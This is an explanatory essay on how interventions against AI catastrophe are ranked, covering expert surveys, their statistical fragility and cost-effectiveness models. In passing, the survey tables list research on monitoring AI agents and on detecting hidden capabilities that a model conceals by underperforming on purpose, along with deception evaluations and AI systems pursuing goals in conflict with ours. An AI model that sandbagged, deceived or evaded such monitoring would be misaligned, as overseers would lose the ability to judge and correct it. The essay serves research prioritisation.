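# How interventions against AI catastrophe are ranked, and whether citation-based rankings track expected impact

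## What does it mean to rank interventions against AI catastrophe?

A ranking of interventions against AI catastrophe orders actions by how much each would lower the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm on a vast scale. The actions range from software that monitors AI systems to treaties between states. Foundations use such rankings to choose grants, governments to choose rules, and researchers to choose projects. No such catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can check the rankings against past cases.

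### Catastrophes and interventions

An AI catastrophe is harm from AI on the scale of mass death, civilisational damage or human extinction. The threshold varies widely between sources. In *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), a transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, "catastrophic risk" starts at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists about research that would prevent "severe harm", defined as the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reserves the top of its severity scale for more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage to a whole civilisation. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and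 Hawthorne, 2026) uses "catastrophe" for cases in which AI systems kill millions or more. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) considers only futures in which all or almost all humans die.

O'Brien and colleagues pair $10 billion in losses with 100 deaths, or $100 million per death. Saeri and colleagues pair $100 billion with a million deaths at the top of their scale, or $100,000 per death. Relative to deaths, a purely financial shock therefore reaches the top of that scale much more easily than it would under O'Brien and colleagues' ratio, so a measure against AI-driven market crashes would look better. Saeri and colleagues concede that the anchors at each level of their scale may not be equivalent.

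Many writers on the subject care about a narrower class of event, existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential (quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*). Cappelen and colleagues include extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, and a loss of human autonomy, but exclude a world in which AI systems hold political power and people still run their own lives. The definition remains unsettled, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) is devoted to the candidates. The choice of definition matters for a ranking because a measure that prevents accidents that kill fifty people may do nothing to prevent extinction.

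An intervention is any action that people take to lower the chance or severity of AI catastrophe. Four examples give an idea of the spread:

- Engineers can build automated tools that monitor AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. This is a technical method.
- A legislature can impose duties on AI companies, as California did with SB 53.
- Governments can agree to ban research that makes AI more capable. Cappelen and colleagues compare such a ban to the agreements against chemical weapons.
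- A foundation can pay for research. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 research areas and planned to spend $40 million on them.

The grant programme is hard to rank alongside the monitoring tools, because a grant lowers risk only through the work it pays for. If the foundation funds monitoring tools, ranking both counts the same benefit twice.

### The quantity that a ranking should track

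The expected impact of an intervention is the amount it would reduce the probability of catastrophe if it worked, multiplied by the chance that it works. Suppose a treaty has a one-in-ten chance of coming into force, and would cut the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point if it did. Its expected impact is a tenth of a percentage point, the same as that of a research project that is certain to cut the probability by a tenth of a point.

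Resources are limited, so the useful figure is expected impact per dollar or per year of work. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, uses the expected good done per unit of resources. O'Brien and colleagues use "risk reduction per marginal dollar". *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an essay that the charity evaluator SoGive commissioned, uses the inverse, the cost of removing one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) of risk.

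People often forget to distinguish an intervention's marginal impact from its total impact. Total impact is everything the intervention achieves with all its funding, while marginal impact is the expected impact of the next unit of money or work, given what others already do. 80,000 Hours gives mass immunisation of children as an example. It is among the most effective health measures known, so governments and large foundations already pay for it, and a new donor can add little.

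According to the same guide, returns usually diminish roughly logarithmically, meaning each doubling of spending produces about the same progress. The value of one more dollar is then inversely proportional to the amount already spent. In an invented example, funders have spent $100 million on one programme, where each doubling cuts the probability of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, and $5 million on another, where each doubling cuts it by 0.05 points. Counted from the first $1 million spent on each, the larger programme has cut the probability by about 1.33 points, roughly eleven times the smaller programme's 0.12. But the next $1 million would cut it by about 0.003 points in the larger programme and 0.013 in the smaller. Correct rankings by total and by marginal impact would therefore put the two programmes in opposite orders.

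Hardly anyone can estimate marginal impact directly, so people usually break it into importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of extra resources would buy, and neglectedness is how little others already spend. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Holden Karnofsky devised the framework around 2013 for the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. In that form the three factors are fractions whose middle terms cancel:

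(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

Here "good done" is the fall in the probability of catastrophe. The last fraction measures neglectedness, because one extra dollar is a much larger percentage increase for a field with a tiny budget than for a well-funded one.

Each factor can mislead on its own. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Few researchers study its causes, but many scientists think it is very hard to do anything about. Similarly, a ranking of dangers, such as the one Saeri and colleagues produced, is not yet a ranking of interventions, because the worst danger may have no good remedy. Neglectedness is the most disputed of the three factors. *A framework for comparing global problems* accepts it as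 a good sign only where others have ignored a problem for bad reasons, and the essay *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours still gives it too much weight.

Not every ranking needs separate scores for importance, tractability and neglectedness. In their survey, O'Brien and colleagues defined tractability as the progress that an additional $10 million would bring over two years. A respondent who answers that question properly already accounts for how crowded the field is, so they could multiply importance by tractability and leave out neglectedness.

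A ranking can give only the order of interventions, or it can also measure how far apart they are. Most published scores support only an ordering, and often a rough one. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* warns that twice the score on a checklist does not imply twice the value. On the 80,000 Hours scale, two points stand for a factor of ten, but the organisation treats a gap of three points or less as a close call, even though three points is nominally a thirtyfold difference in effectiveness. A rough ordering may be enough for a funder choosing a single project, but a funder dividing $50 million among ten projects needs some idea of how much they differ in value.

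### Five steps from a list to an order

Every ranking, however elaborate, comes about in five steps: someone lists the options, chooses a criterion, gathers evidence, combines it and sorts the result.

A ranking can include only the options that its makers list. O'Brien and colleagues listed 105 areas of technical research and deliberately left out governance, so their results could not include laws or treaties, whatever respondents thought of them.

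How finely the compiler of a ranking divides the options matters just as much. Suppose, with invented figures, that we are comparing three interventions: an international agreement, better information security at AI companies, and evaluations (tests of what a model can do). There are four types of evaluation. Each type costs $10 million, as does each of the other two interventions, and everyone agrees on how many basis points of risk each would remove.

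| Place | Evaluations as one entry | Evaluations as four entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | International agreement (6) | Biological-weapons evaluations (9) |
| 2 | Evaluations (5.5 on average) | Cyber evaluations (7) |
| 3 | Information security (5) | International agreement (6) |
| 4 | | Information security (5) |
| 5 | | Deception evaluations (4) |
| 6 | | Persuasion evaluations (2) |

The agreement drops from first place to third although nobody has changed their mind. A merged entry is ranked by the average of its varieties, so splitting it can move the best variety up the ranking. 80,000 Hours describes the same effect with malaria, which looks more pressing than "global health" because it is one of the most promising parts of global health. If the ranking were by total impact, merging would have the opposite effect. The four varieties together remove 22 basis points, so evaluations as a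 single entry would come first by a wide margin.

Real lists differ a great deal in how finely they divide entries and how much those entries overlap. Saeri and colleagues' panel rated 24 risks, which earlier researchers had distilled from 1,725 entries in published frameworks. Some of the 24 still overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could fit under "dangerous capabilities" or "weapons and cyberattacks". O'Brien and colleagues listed evaluations of biological, cyber and deceptive capabilities separately, and six of their top ten entries were evaluations. That result may partly reflect enthusiasm for evaluations, but they could have taken only one of the ten places if they had been listed as a single entry.

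Ranking the same options by importance and by cost-effectiveness can produce quite different lists. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, the AI security company Irregular's announcement of a joint paper with the research institute RAND, reports a top ten for each criterion. The most important priorities tend to need large institutions, governments or deep technical research. The most cost-effective ones are more modest, such as shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response routines, so a government and a small foundation could reasonably follow different lists.

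**Gathering evidence.** In medicine, randomised trials can show which interventions work best. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* argues that such trials are impossible here, because nobody can run several copies of the world with a different policy in each. People who compile rankings use three substitutes instead.

In an expert survey, researchers ask specialists to rate each intervention and then pool the answers. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), for instance, reports how far specialists agreed that each measure would be effective in four areas of risk, and which measures they each chose for their top ten.

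Someone building a cost-effectiveness model lists the steps by which a grant could reduce the risk of catastrophe, estimates the chance that each step succeeds, and divides the resulting reduction in risk by the cost. Much of the input is one person's judgement, and *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* acknowledges that the output may fail to convince other people, or even the modeller.

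In a literature count, the compiler takes the routes to catastrophe described in published papers, draws them as a causal graph (a diagram with arrows from causes to effects), and counts the paths on which each intervention appears. *The AI risk repository* (2024) uses a related method to catalogue risks from published frameworks, but it doesn't count paths. Its compilers chose one of their starting taxonomies partly because other papers cited it often.

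How scores are combined can decide which of two closely matched interventions ranks higher. Suppose one scores 5 for importance and 3 for tractability, and another scores 4 and 3.9. Adding the scores puts the first ahead, 8 to 7.9, but multiplying them puts the second ahead, 15.6 to 15, because multiplication penalises a weak factor more heavily. The 80,000 Hours scores are logarithms, so it is correct to add them. Ratings from 1 to 5 for how strongly someone agrees with a statement have no such mathematical basis, so whether to add or multiply them is largely a matter of taste.

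The compiler still has to decide which options to include. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 of their 105 areas because too few people had rated them. An area missing from the final table may be a poor idea, or it may have had only two respondents.

### Lists without an order

Some writers deliberately stop after the first step. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* describes four kinds of intervention: alignment research (work on giving AI systems the goals their makers intend), standards and monitoring, successful and careful AI companies, and information security. It does not rank them, on the grounds that modest success with any one helps a little, great success helps a lot, and each can help even if the others go badly. It suggests that personal fit is a reasonable way for most people to choose, since a good security engineer will probably do more in security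 than in a mediocre attempt at alignment theory. This advice is more useful to someone choosing a job than to a foundation, which has money to allocate but no personal skills to match to the work. The author does acknowledge having views on which of the four most needs attention at the margin.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen et al.) gives a deeper reason for caution, arguing that the right strategy depends on how we expect humanity to survive. It describes four ways this could happen: the science stalls, humanity bans the research, powerful AI systems turn out to have goals that do not lead them to destroy us, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. It treats these as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. For example, it says that someone relying on a ban should prepare to use the first serious AI accidents to push for one, while someone relying on oversight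 should invest in monitoring.

With layers like these, the value of strengthening one depends on how likely the others are to fail. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only two layers matter, that a ban has a 90% chance of failing, and that oversight fails half the time if there is no ban. The risk is 45%. Making oversight ten percentage points more reliable removes 9 points of risk, and making the ban ten points more likely removes 5. If a pessimist instead puts oversight's chance of failure at 95%, the same improvement to the ban removes 9.5 points and the one to oversight still removes 9, so the order reverses. Two people can therefore agree about what each intervention would do to its own layer and still rank the two differently.

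O'Brien and colleagues defend ranking despite these difficulties. They note that several surveys of the field, including the International AI Safety Report, describe research directions without comparing them. Without a ranking, they argue, funders and newcomers may follow the most visible laboratories and the prevailing lines of research, crowding out less publicised work that would reduce risk more.

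## What do expert surveys measure, and which interventions do they put first?

O'Brien and colleagues asked experts to rate a list of interventions that is unusually long for an expert survey, and published the average ratings for every area they ranked. Readers can use these averages to check how the order came about and how easily it could have been different.

### 53 researchers rate 105 research areas

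Between December 2024 and March 2025 the team invited 515 researchers, and about one in ten took part. Most of those invited had written a paper that the team had picked to illustrate an area, so people with well-known papers were more likely to be invited. Each respondent chose the fields they knew from a list of 20, such as robustness or privacy, and then rated the areas within those fields. On average, a respondent rated about ten of the 105 areas, and an area received about five ratings.

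Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area of research, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), but did not estimate how much risk the area would remove. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The team averaged the answers to each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, which can run from 1 to 25.

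| Place | Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Evaluations of deception and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
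| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7 | Metrics and evaluations for groups of agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of groups of agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |

The sixth area is abilities that a model has but does not show in tests, perhaps because it underperforms on purpose. Below the top eight, scores fall slowly, to 17.00 for the fifteenth area and 14.00 for the one halfway down the list of 76. Theories of why deep learning works rank near the bottom, and the study of how training algorithms reach a solution ranks last, with 4.67.

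This order depends heavily on the choice of $10 million and two years. Better access controls around a model's weights (its learned numbers) come joint third for importance, at 4.75, but rank 44th overall because respondents gave them only 2.75 for tractability. Secure supply chains for AI hardware and software score 4.57 for importance and rank 41st. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes, lasting two to five years, for such security work. A government with $500 million to spend might well put this work first, but respondents did not assess what that sum would achieve.

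The published shortlist also doesn't match the team's description of it, which says that all 15 "most promising" areas average at least 4 on both questions. Two of them average less than 4 on tractability: the safety of interactions between agents (3.86) and the study of how language models reason (3.50). Two areas that do average at least 4 on both questions, communication between agents and aligning AI with several value systems at once, rank 16th and 19th and are not on the shortlist. The team seems to have taken the 15 areas with the highest product of the two scores.

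### How much of the order is chance

A different handful of experts would have given somewhat different averages. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, is the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers) divided by the square root of the number of answers. With eight ratings and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 1 ÷ √8, or about 0.35. The average from a very large group of similar experts could then easily be 0.7 points higher or lower, on a scale only four points long. With four ratings and the same standard deviation, the standard error rises to 0.5.

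Multiplying two uncertain averages makes matters worse. If I is the average for importance and T the average for tractability, the standard error of their product is approximately

√[(T × standard error of I)² + (I × standard error of T)²]

For an area that averages 4.25 on both questions, with eight ratings and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the promise score is 2.1 points. Two such areas would have to differ by about 5.9 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The gap between first and fifteenth place is smaller than that, at 4.25 points.

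A standard deviation of 1 is probably too high for the top of the table, because answers that average 4.7 out of 5 cannot vary much. The rough 95% ranges below instead use the actual variances, which O'Brien and colleagues published only for the areas on which respondents agreed most and least. The calculation treats the two ratings as independent, but people who like an area probably rate it highly on both questions, which would make the true ranges wider.

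| Research area | Ratings | Promise | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of AI agents | 9 | 19.70 | 16.9 to 22.5 |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 16 | 18.59 | 17.0 to 20.2 |
| Datacentre security | 7 | 14.20 | 8.3 to 20.1 |
| Provably safe AI architectures | 12 | 13.06 | 8.2 to 18.0 |

The first two are among the five areas respondents agreed on most, but even so, the range for monitoring stretches from below fifteenth place to above first. Datacentre security ranks 34th, but its range extends into the top five. Respondents disagreed about it so much that hardly any of them held a view close to the average.

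First place is especially fragile. Four people rated the tractability of forecasting new capabilities, but only three of them rated its importance, and all three chose "strongly agree" (5). If the fourth had chosen "agree" (4), the area's promise would have dropped to 20.19, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations would have ranked first.

Four of the top five areas have only three or four ratings, as do the bottom three. This pattern would be expected if chance determined much of the ranking, since small groups produce extreme averages more often than large ones. If we count only areas with at least six ratings on both questions, the ranking becomes monitoring of agents, detection of hidden capabilities, metrics for groups of agents, security of groups of agents, and safety in interactions between agents. This excludes the evaluations of biological, cyber and deceptive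 capabilities, which may still be excellent investments, but the survey has too few answers to establish whether they are.

The broad pattern is more reliable than the exact order because it pools ratings across many areas. Nine of the top 15 areas concern evaluation, detection or monitoring, and practical work generally ranks above theory. But areas in the same field share most of their raters, which makes even the broad pattern less certain. For example, all the areas on interactions between agents made the top 30, but that result comes from about seven people.

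### 76 specialists rate 27 measures for AI companies

Surveys of company practices and regulation go back slightly further. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 experts on safety practices at AI laboratories, and O'Brien and colleagues modelled their own survey partly on that one. A larger survey followed in August 2024. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Risto Uuk and colleagues approached 303 specialists, and 76 completed the questionnaire. They included 29 in AI safety, 14 in discrimination and bias, 13 in democratic processes, 12 in biological and similar weapons risks, and 8 in critical infrastructure. The survey covered the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so its results reflect an earlier stage of the debate.

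Uuk and colleagues asked respondents how far they agreed that each of 27 measures a company could take would effectively reduce each of four kinds of harm that the European Union's AI Act treats as systemic risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons and public-health risks, and harmful bias. They told respondents to assume that the law required the measure, that the company carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. The ratings therefore describe effectiveness under nearly ideal conditions, and don't account for cost or the chance that a legislature would pass the law.

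The team singled out eight measures based on these ratings and on how often respondents put a measure among their ten favourites. The table gives the share of respondents who agreed that each measure would work, for the risks where agreement was lowest and highest.

| Measure | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
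| Risk assessments before release | 70% | 86% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66% | 75% |
| Outside review of a company's own tests | 63% | 83% |
| Third-party audits before release | 62% | 87% |
| Risk committees and similar governance structures | 59% | 79% |
| Filtering of dangerous inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |
| Red lines that halt development | 51% | 78% |

Which measures rank highest depends partly on the risk. Filtering ranks fourth of the eight measures by its best result across the four risks, but joint last by its worst. Whistleblower protections rank last by their best result but third by their worst, presumably because an employee can report almost any kind of problem. A measure that does moderately well against all four risks may be a poor choice for a funder who cares only about catastrophic misuse.

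The gaps in this table are small too, although 76 answers give much more precise estimates than four. If 70% of 76 people agree with a statement, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 60% to 80%. Comparisons between measures are somewhat more precise because the same people rated all of them.

The samples are again very small when split by professional field. Uuk and colleagues report that incident reporting, third-party audits and pre-release risk assessments had strong support across the different groups of experts. But the critical infrastructure group had only eight specialists, so one person changing their mind would move its figure by 12.5 percentage points. Smaller differences between fields therefore mean little.

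When respondents chose ten measures, the order was somewhat different. Third-party audits came first, ahead of incident reporting, and almost two thirds of respondents included them. Access to models for approved outside researchers ranked lower than in the separate ratings, and bans on high-stakes uses ranked higher. One plausible reason is that the measures overlap, since giving other outsiders access to a model adds less once independent auditors can examine it. If so, the ten-measure question comes closer to measuring marginal impact than the separate ratings do. Uuk and colleagues mention that each additional measure may contribute less, but they also warn that respondents may just have answered a long questionnaire inconsistently.

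Hardly anyone rejected a measure as technically impossible; the highest share was 9%, for identity checks on customers who want access to risky models. But some respondents were much more doubtful in their written comments, particularly about removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model and assessing a model's risks before it is built. Only 24 people commented on feasibility, so it is hard to tell whether the sceptics were a vocal minority or the others had not thought much about it.

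### What a survey of risks implies about mitigation

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rank risks, but one of their questions bears on interventions. Their study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 participants completed all three. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

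They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue existing practices and add no measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to address the risks. For five of the 24 risks, the table gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome (which may be purely financial) under each scenario and the implied proportional reduction.

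| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | Implied cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI systems pursuing goals in conflict with ours | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

On these figures, experts think sensible and affordable measures would remove roughly two fifths to three fifths of the catastrophic risk within five years, which is a lot to expect. Substantial risk would remain. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five still did, and none fell below 5%.

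Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the last column as a ranking by tractability, with competition first. A larger fall in percentage points might mean that a risk is easier to reduce, that work on it is already under way, or only that a high figure has further to fall. Proportional cuts partly correct for the last of these, and they are similar for the other four risks, at 39% to 47%. Perhaps many experts used a rule of thumb, such as taking off a bit less than half, without thinking through particular measures for each risk.

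Competition stands out, but this may be because the scenario asks experts to imagine that governments and companies are already making an effort. Competition is much milder when the competitors agree to be careful, and getting them to agree is the hard part. Several experts named race pressure as a cause of the most severe risks.

The team deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short because it worried that a specific budget would anchor people's answers. As a result, one expert may have pictured voluntary testing and another a licensing law with inspections, so the average of their answers doesn't estimate the effect of any particular policy. The team also didn't ask how likely governments and companies are to make the effort, so the figures give only the benefit if mitigation happens.

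The study is also unreliable on the order of the top risks. The five rated most severe had average severities between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. The 95% intervals for catastrophe under business as usual overlap, at 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation.

### Who answers, and what their agreement means

A fair criticism of these surveys is that the respondents chose themselves. The completion rates were about 10% for the 2025 survey and 25% for the 2024 one. In the Delphi study, 20% of the people the team invited, directly or through colleagues, completed the survey, and others volunteered through a public form. People who think AI is dangerous are probably more willing to spend an hour answering questions about its dangers.

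This worry matters less for a ranking, because the order stays the same if alarmed respondents rate every option a point higher. The order can change if people who prefer particular options are more likely to respond, and there is some sign of that. O'Brien and colleagues spread their invitations fairly evenly across fields, and later approached another 45 people in fields with too few responses. Even so, every area in fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy received too few ratings to be ranked.

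The missing areas include some that look important elsewhere. One is auditing mechanisms, although third-party audits were the most popular choice in the 2024 survey's lists of ten. Others are methods for preventing AI from concentrating power, a risk the Delphi panel counted among the five most severe, and evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research. Industry is also poorly represented in the 2024 survey, with 6 of 76 respondents, although people in industry would have to carry out the measures.

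All three teams relied at least partly on people with a professional interest in what they were rating. The 2025 survey did this by design, since respondents rated only the fields they had picked. O'Brien and colleagues find it encouraging that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, but this is unsurprising given that each had rated about ten areas close to their own expertise.

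The defence of asking specialists is that outsiders know less, and that the ranking stays the same if everyone overrates their own work equally. Some evidence suggests that the bias is not overwhelming. The three people who rated the theory of deep learning gave its areas between 2.00 and 2.67 for importance, so they evidently did not expect their subject to prevent many disasters. In the Delphi study, specialists ranked overreliance on AI 20th of the 24 risks by severity, while the whole panel, choosing from the full list, ranked it 8th among its top concerns. The two questions differ, but the specialists seem to have been less worried about this risk than the panel as a whole.

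This defence doesn't fully work. The ranking is only reliable if the bias is equal across fields, and the 2025 survey would show the same table if theorists rated their areas modestly and evaluators rated theirs enthusiastically. Since few people rated areas in many fields, there is no good way to tell a promising field from one with generous raters. Having everyone rate a few common areas would help the team adjust for generosity. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest recording each respondent's field and using it in the analysis, which their anonymous survey did not allow.

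The most serious problem is that two of the three surveys measure how many people agree that an intervention works, or how strongly they agree, but readers treat the results as a measure of how well it works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all experts are sure incident reporting would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1%, and that they consider this enough to call it effective. Half of them think a binding red line would cut the risk by 30%, and the other half think it would do nothing. Incident reporting gets 100% agreement and the red line gets 50%. But if we give both halves equal weight, the red line's expected risk reduction is 15%, fifteen times that of incident reporting. A survey of this kind favours modest measures that nobody objects to over ambitious ones that divide experts.

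Something like this may have happened in practice. Before the main survey, Uuk and colleagues asked 15 people attending a conference in California to rate the likely effectiveness of 37 measures. Red lines came first in the list of highest-rated measures, followed by moving company staff from capabilities to safety, but no measure was rated "extremely effective" by a majority. In the main survey, which asked for agreement, red lines were near the bottom of the top eight and the staffing measure was not among them. The change is in the expected direction, but it proves little because the earlier exercise had only 15 participants and the two used different wording.

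The scales also do not distinguish useless interventions from harmful ones, because the lowest answer, "strongly disagree", covers both. One respondent in the 2025 survey worried that research on forecasting new capabilities, the top-ranked area, could also help developers build more dangerous systems.

O'Brien and colleagues might reply that busy experts can handle little more than a short scale, and that experts asked for a percentage would mostly be guessing. They present their results only as directional. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues shows that asking for probabilities is feasible, but its experts still differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was after three rounds of reading each other's reasons. That is inconvenient for anyone who wants a single ranking, but it is more informative than an average of agreement scores because a funder can see how much depends on which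 experts they believe. Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study on how effective and tractable different mitigations are, which would clearly improve on all three surveys.

The 2024 and 2025 surveys do agree on one point. Respondents in 2024 favoured audits and risk assessments before release, and those in 2025 favoured tests for dangerous capabilities, which such audits and assessments would use. This is some evidence for finding out what models can do before they cause harm, particularly as the two teams gave respondents quite different lists of options. The evidence would be stronger if the surveys had drawn on separate communities, but Joe O'Brien, who led the 2025 survey, was a respondent in 2024. At least eight of the 57 respondents whom Uuk and colleagues thank by name are also listed as contributing authors on the Delphi study, and many of the people on that list sat on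 the study's panel. These experts read the same papers and attend the same meetings, so surveying them again adds much less evidence than surveying a separate group would.

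## How do cost-effectiveness models order interventions, and how firm is the order?

Surveys of agreement leave out how much risk an intervention would remove. A cost-effectiveness model asks for that figure and divides it by the price:

(probability of catastrophe × chance of success × fraction of the risk removed) ÷ cost

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10%, and a $10 million project has a 5% chance of removing 2% of that risk. The expected reduction is 10% × 5% × 2% = 0.01%, or one basis point, so the project costs $10 million per basis point of risk removed.

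Someone who thinks the probability of catastrophe is only 1% will estimate a cost of $100 million per basis point. But the estimated cost of every other project on the list also rises tenfold, so the order stays the same. All the projects share this probability, so it cancels out when we compare any two of them. This is useful because people argue more about the probability of catastrophe than about anything else in the formula.

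Costs are usually easy to estimate, so the order of interventions depends mainly on the chance of success and the fraction of risk removed, which are the factors we know least about. Modellers estimate these from their own judgement, expert surveys or much-cited papers.

The probability of catastrophe cancels out of a comparison only when both projects address the same catastrophe. If one project guards against terrorists who use AI to make a bioweapon and another against AI systems with goals of their own, each needs its own probability, and people who disagree about which danger is bigger will rank the two differently. The probability also matters when a funder compares AI projects with malaria nets or decides how much to spend in total.

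### How much to spend is a separate question

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, tackles the question of the total. In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which strikes at the end of a period of several years. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, is the one at which another dollar does as much good in either use:

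s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk of extinction × value of remaining life

Here effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, Jones gets 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of GDP.

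The full version lets the risk fall as spending x rises:

risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

In Jones's baseline case, the risk without any spending (δ₀) is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it (φ = 0.5). The parameter α, which governs how quickly spending reduces the risk, is set so that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The danger comes after ten years, and the model gives no weight to future generations. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. That figure drops to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and rises to 29.5% if future people count as much as a second population of today's size.

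Jones then ran 10 million simulations with uncertain inputs drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0% and 2% and a share of that risk that spending could remove between 0% and 100%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations but zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. In the baseline case, making spending five times less effective is enough to reduce the best share to zero.

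The baseline result, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years, cannot be right. It would cost 1.58 years' income to eliminate part of the removable risk, yet by Jones's own reckoning eliminating all of it is worth only about 0.6 of a year's income. The January 2025 draft seems to count ten years of the spending's effect but only one year of its cost. If we count all ten years of cost, the first dollar brings only about 42 cents of benefit, and the best share at the baseline is zero. For spending to break even, a year's GDP would have to eliminate about 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%. The rough figure of 1.8% has the same problem and shrinks tenfold if the period lasts ten years. In the abstract of a later version, Jones concludes a little more cautiously that spending at least 1% of GDP a year "can be justified" in most of the cases considered.

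Safety spending could still be worthwhile, but that depends almost entirely on how effective we assume it to be, and Jones doesn't derive the 50% from any data. His baseline is very pessimistic. In the model, spending 1% of US GDP, about $290 billion, would remove roughly 0.35 basis points of risk, which works out to $840 billion per basis point. The project in the worked case removed a whole basis point for $10 million. At $10 million a life, one basis point of risk to 340 million Americans is worth about $340 billion, so if even a few real projects are as good as the worked case, a government should fund them at once.

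Even a flawless version of this model could only be used to size a budget. Its single x could stand for treaties, monitoring software or anything else, so it can't help anyone choose among interventions. People still use it to argue for a cause as a whole. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), Impatient_Longtermist (2025) reads Jones as calling for the United States to spend $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, 3,000 to 15,000 times what the whole world spent on AI safety in 2024. A commenter objected that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less than the $10 million per life in the model. Impatient_Longtermist agreed but said Jones was addressing policymakers, who use the $10 million figure for everything else.

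### What a basis point costs

The commenter's objection depends on a distinction that *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* also draws, between what a basis point is worth and the lowest price at which someone can buy one. People who confuse the two arrive at very different thresholds. When an EA Forum user asked in 2021 how much people would pay for a basis point, the answers ranged from $100 million to more than $70 billion. Only the lowest available price matters to a funder choosing among AI projects, and the essay proposes three benchmarks for judging whether a price is good.

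The most demanding benchmark is all the money available for reducing existential risk ($3 billion to $15 billion) divided by the total risk (7% to 30%), or about $5 million per basis point. At that price, funders could eliminate the whole risk with the money they have, so they should readily fund anything cheaper.

The essay's other extreme is a hypothetical project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and cuts the risk from 100% to zero, at a cost of around $3 billion per basis point. A funder should reject any intervention that costs more per basis point, because it could not solve the problem even if much of humanity worked on it.

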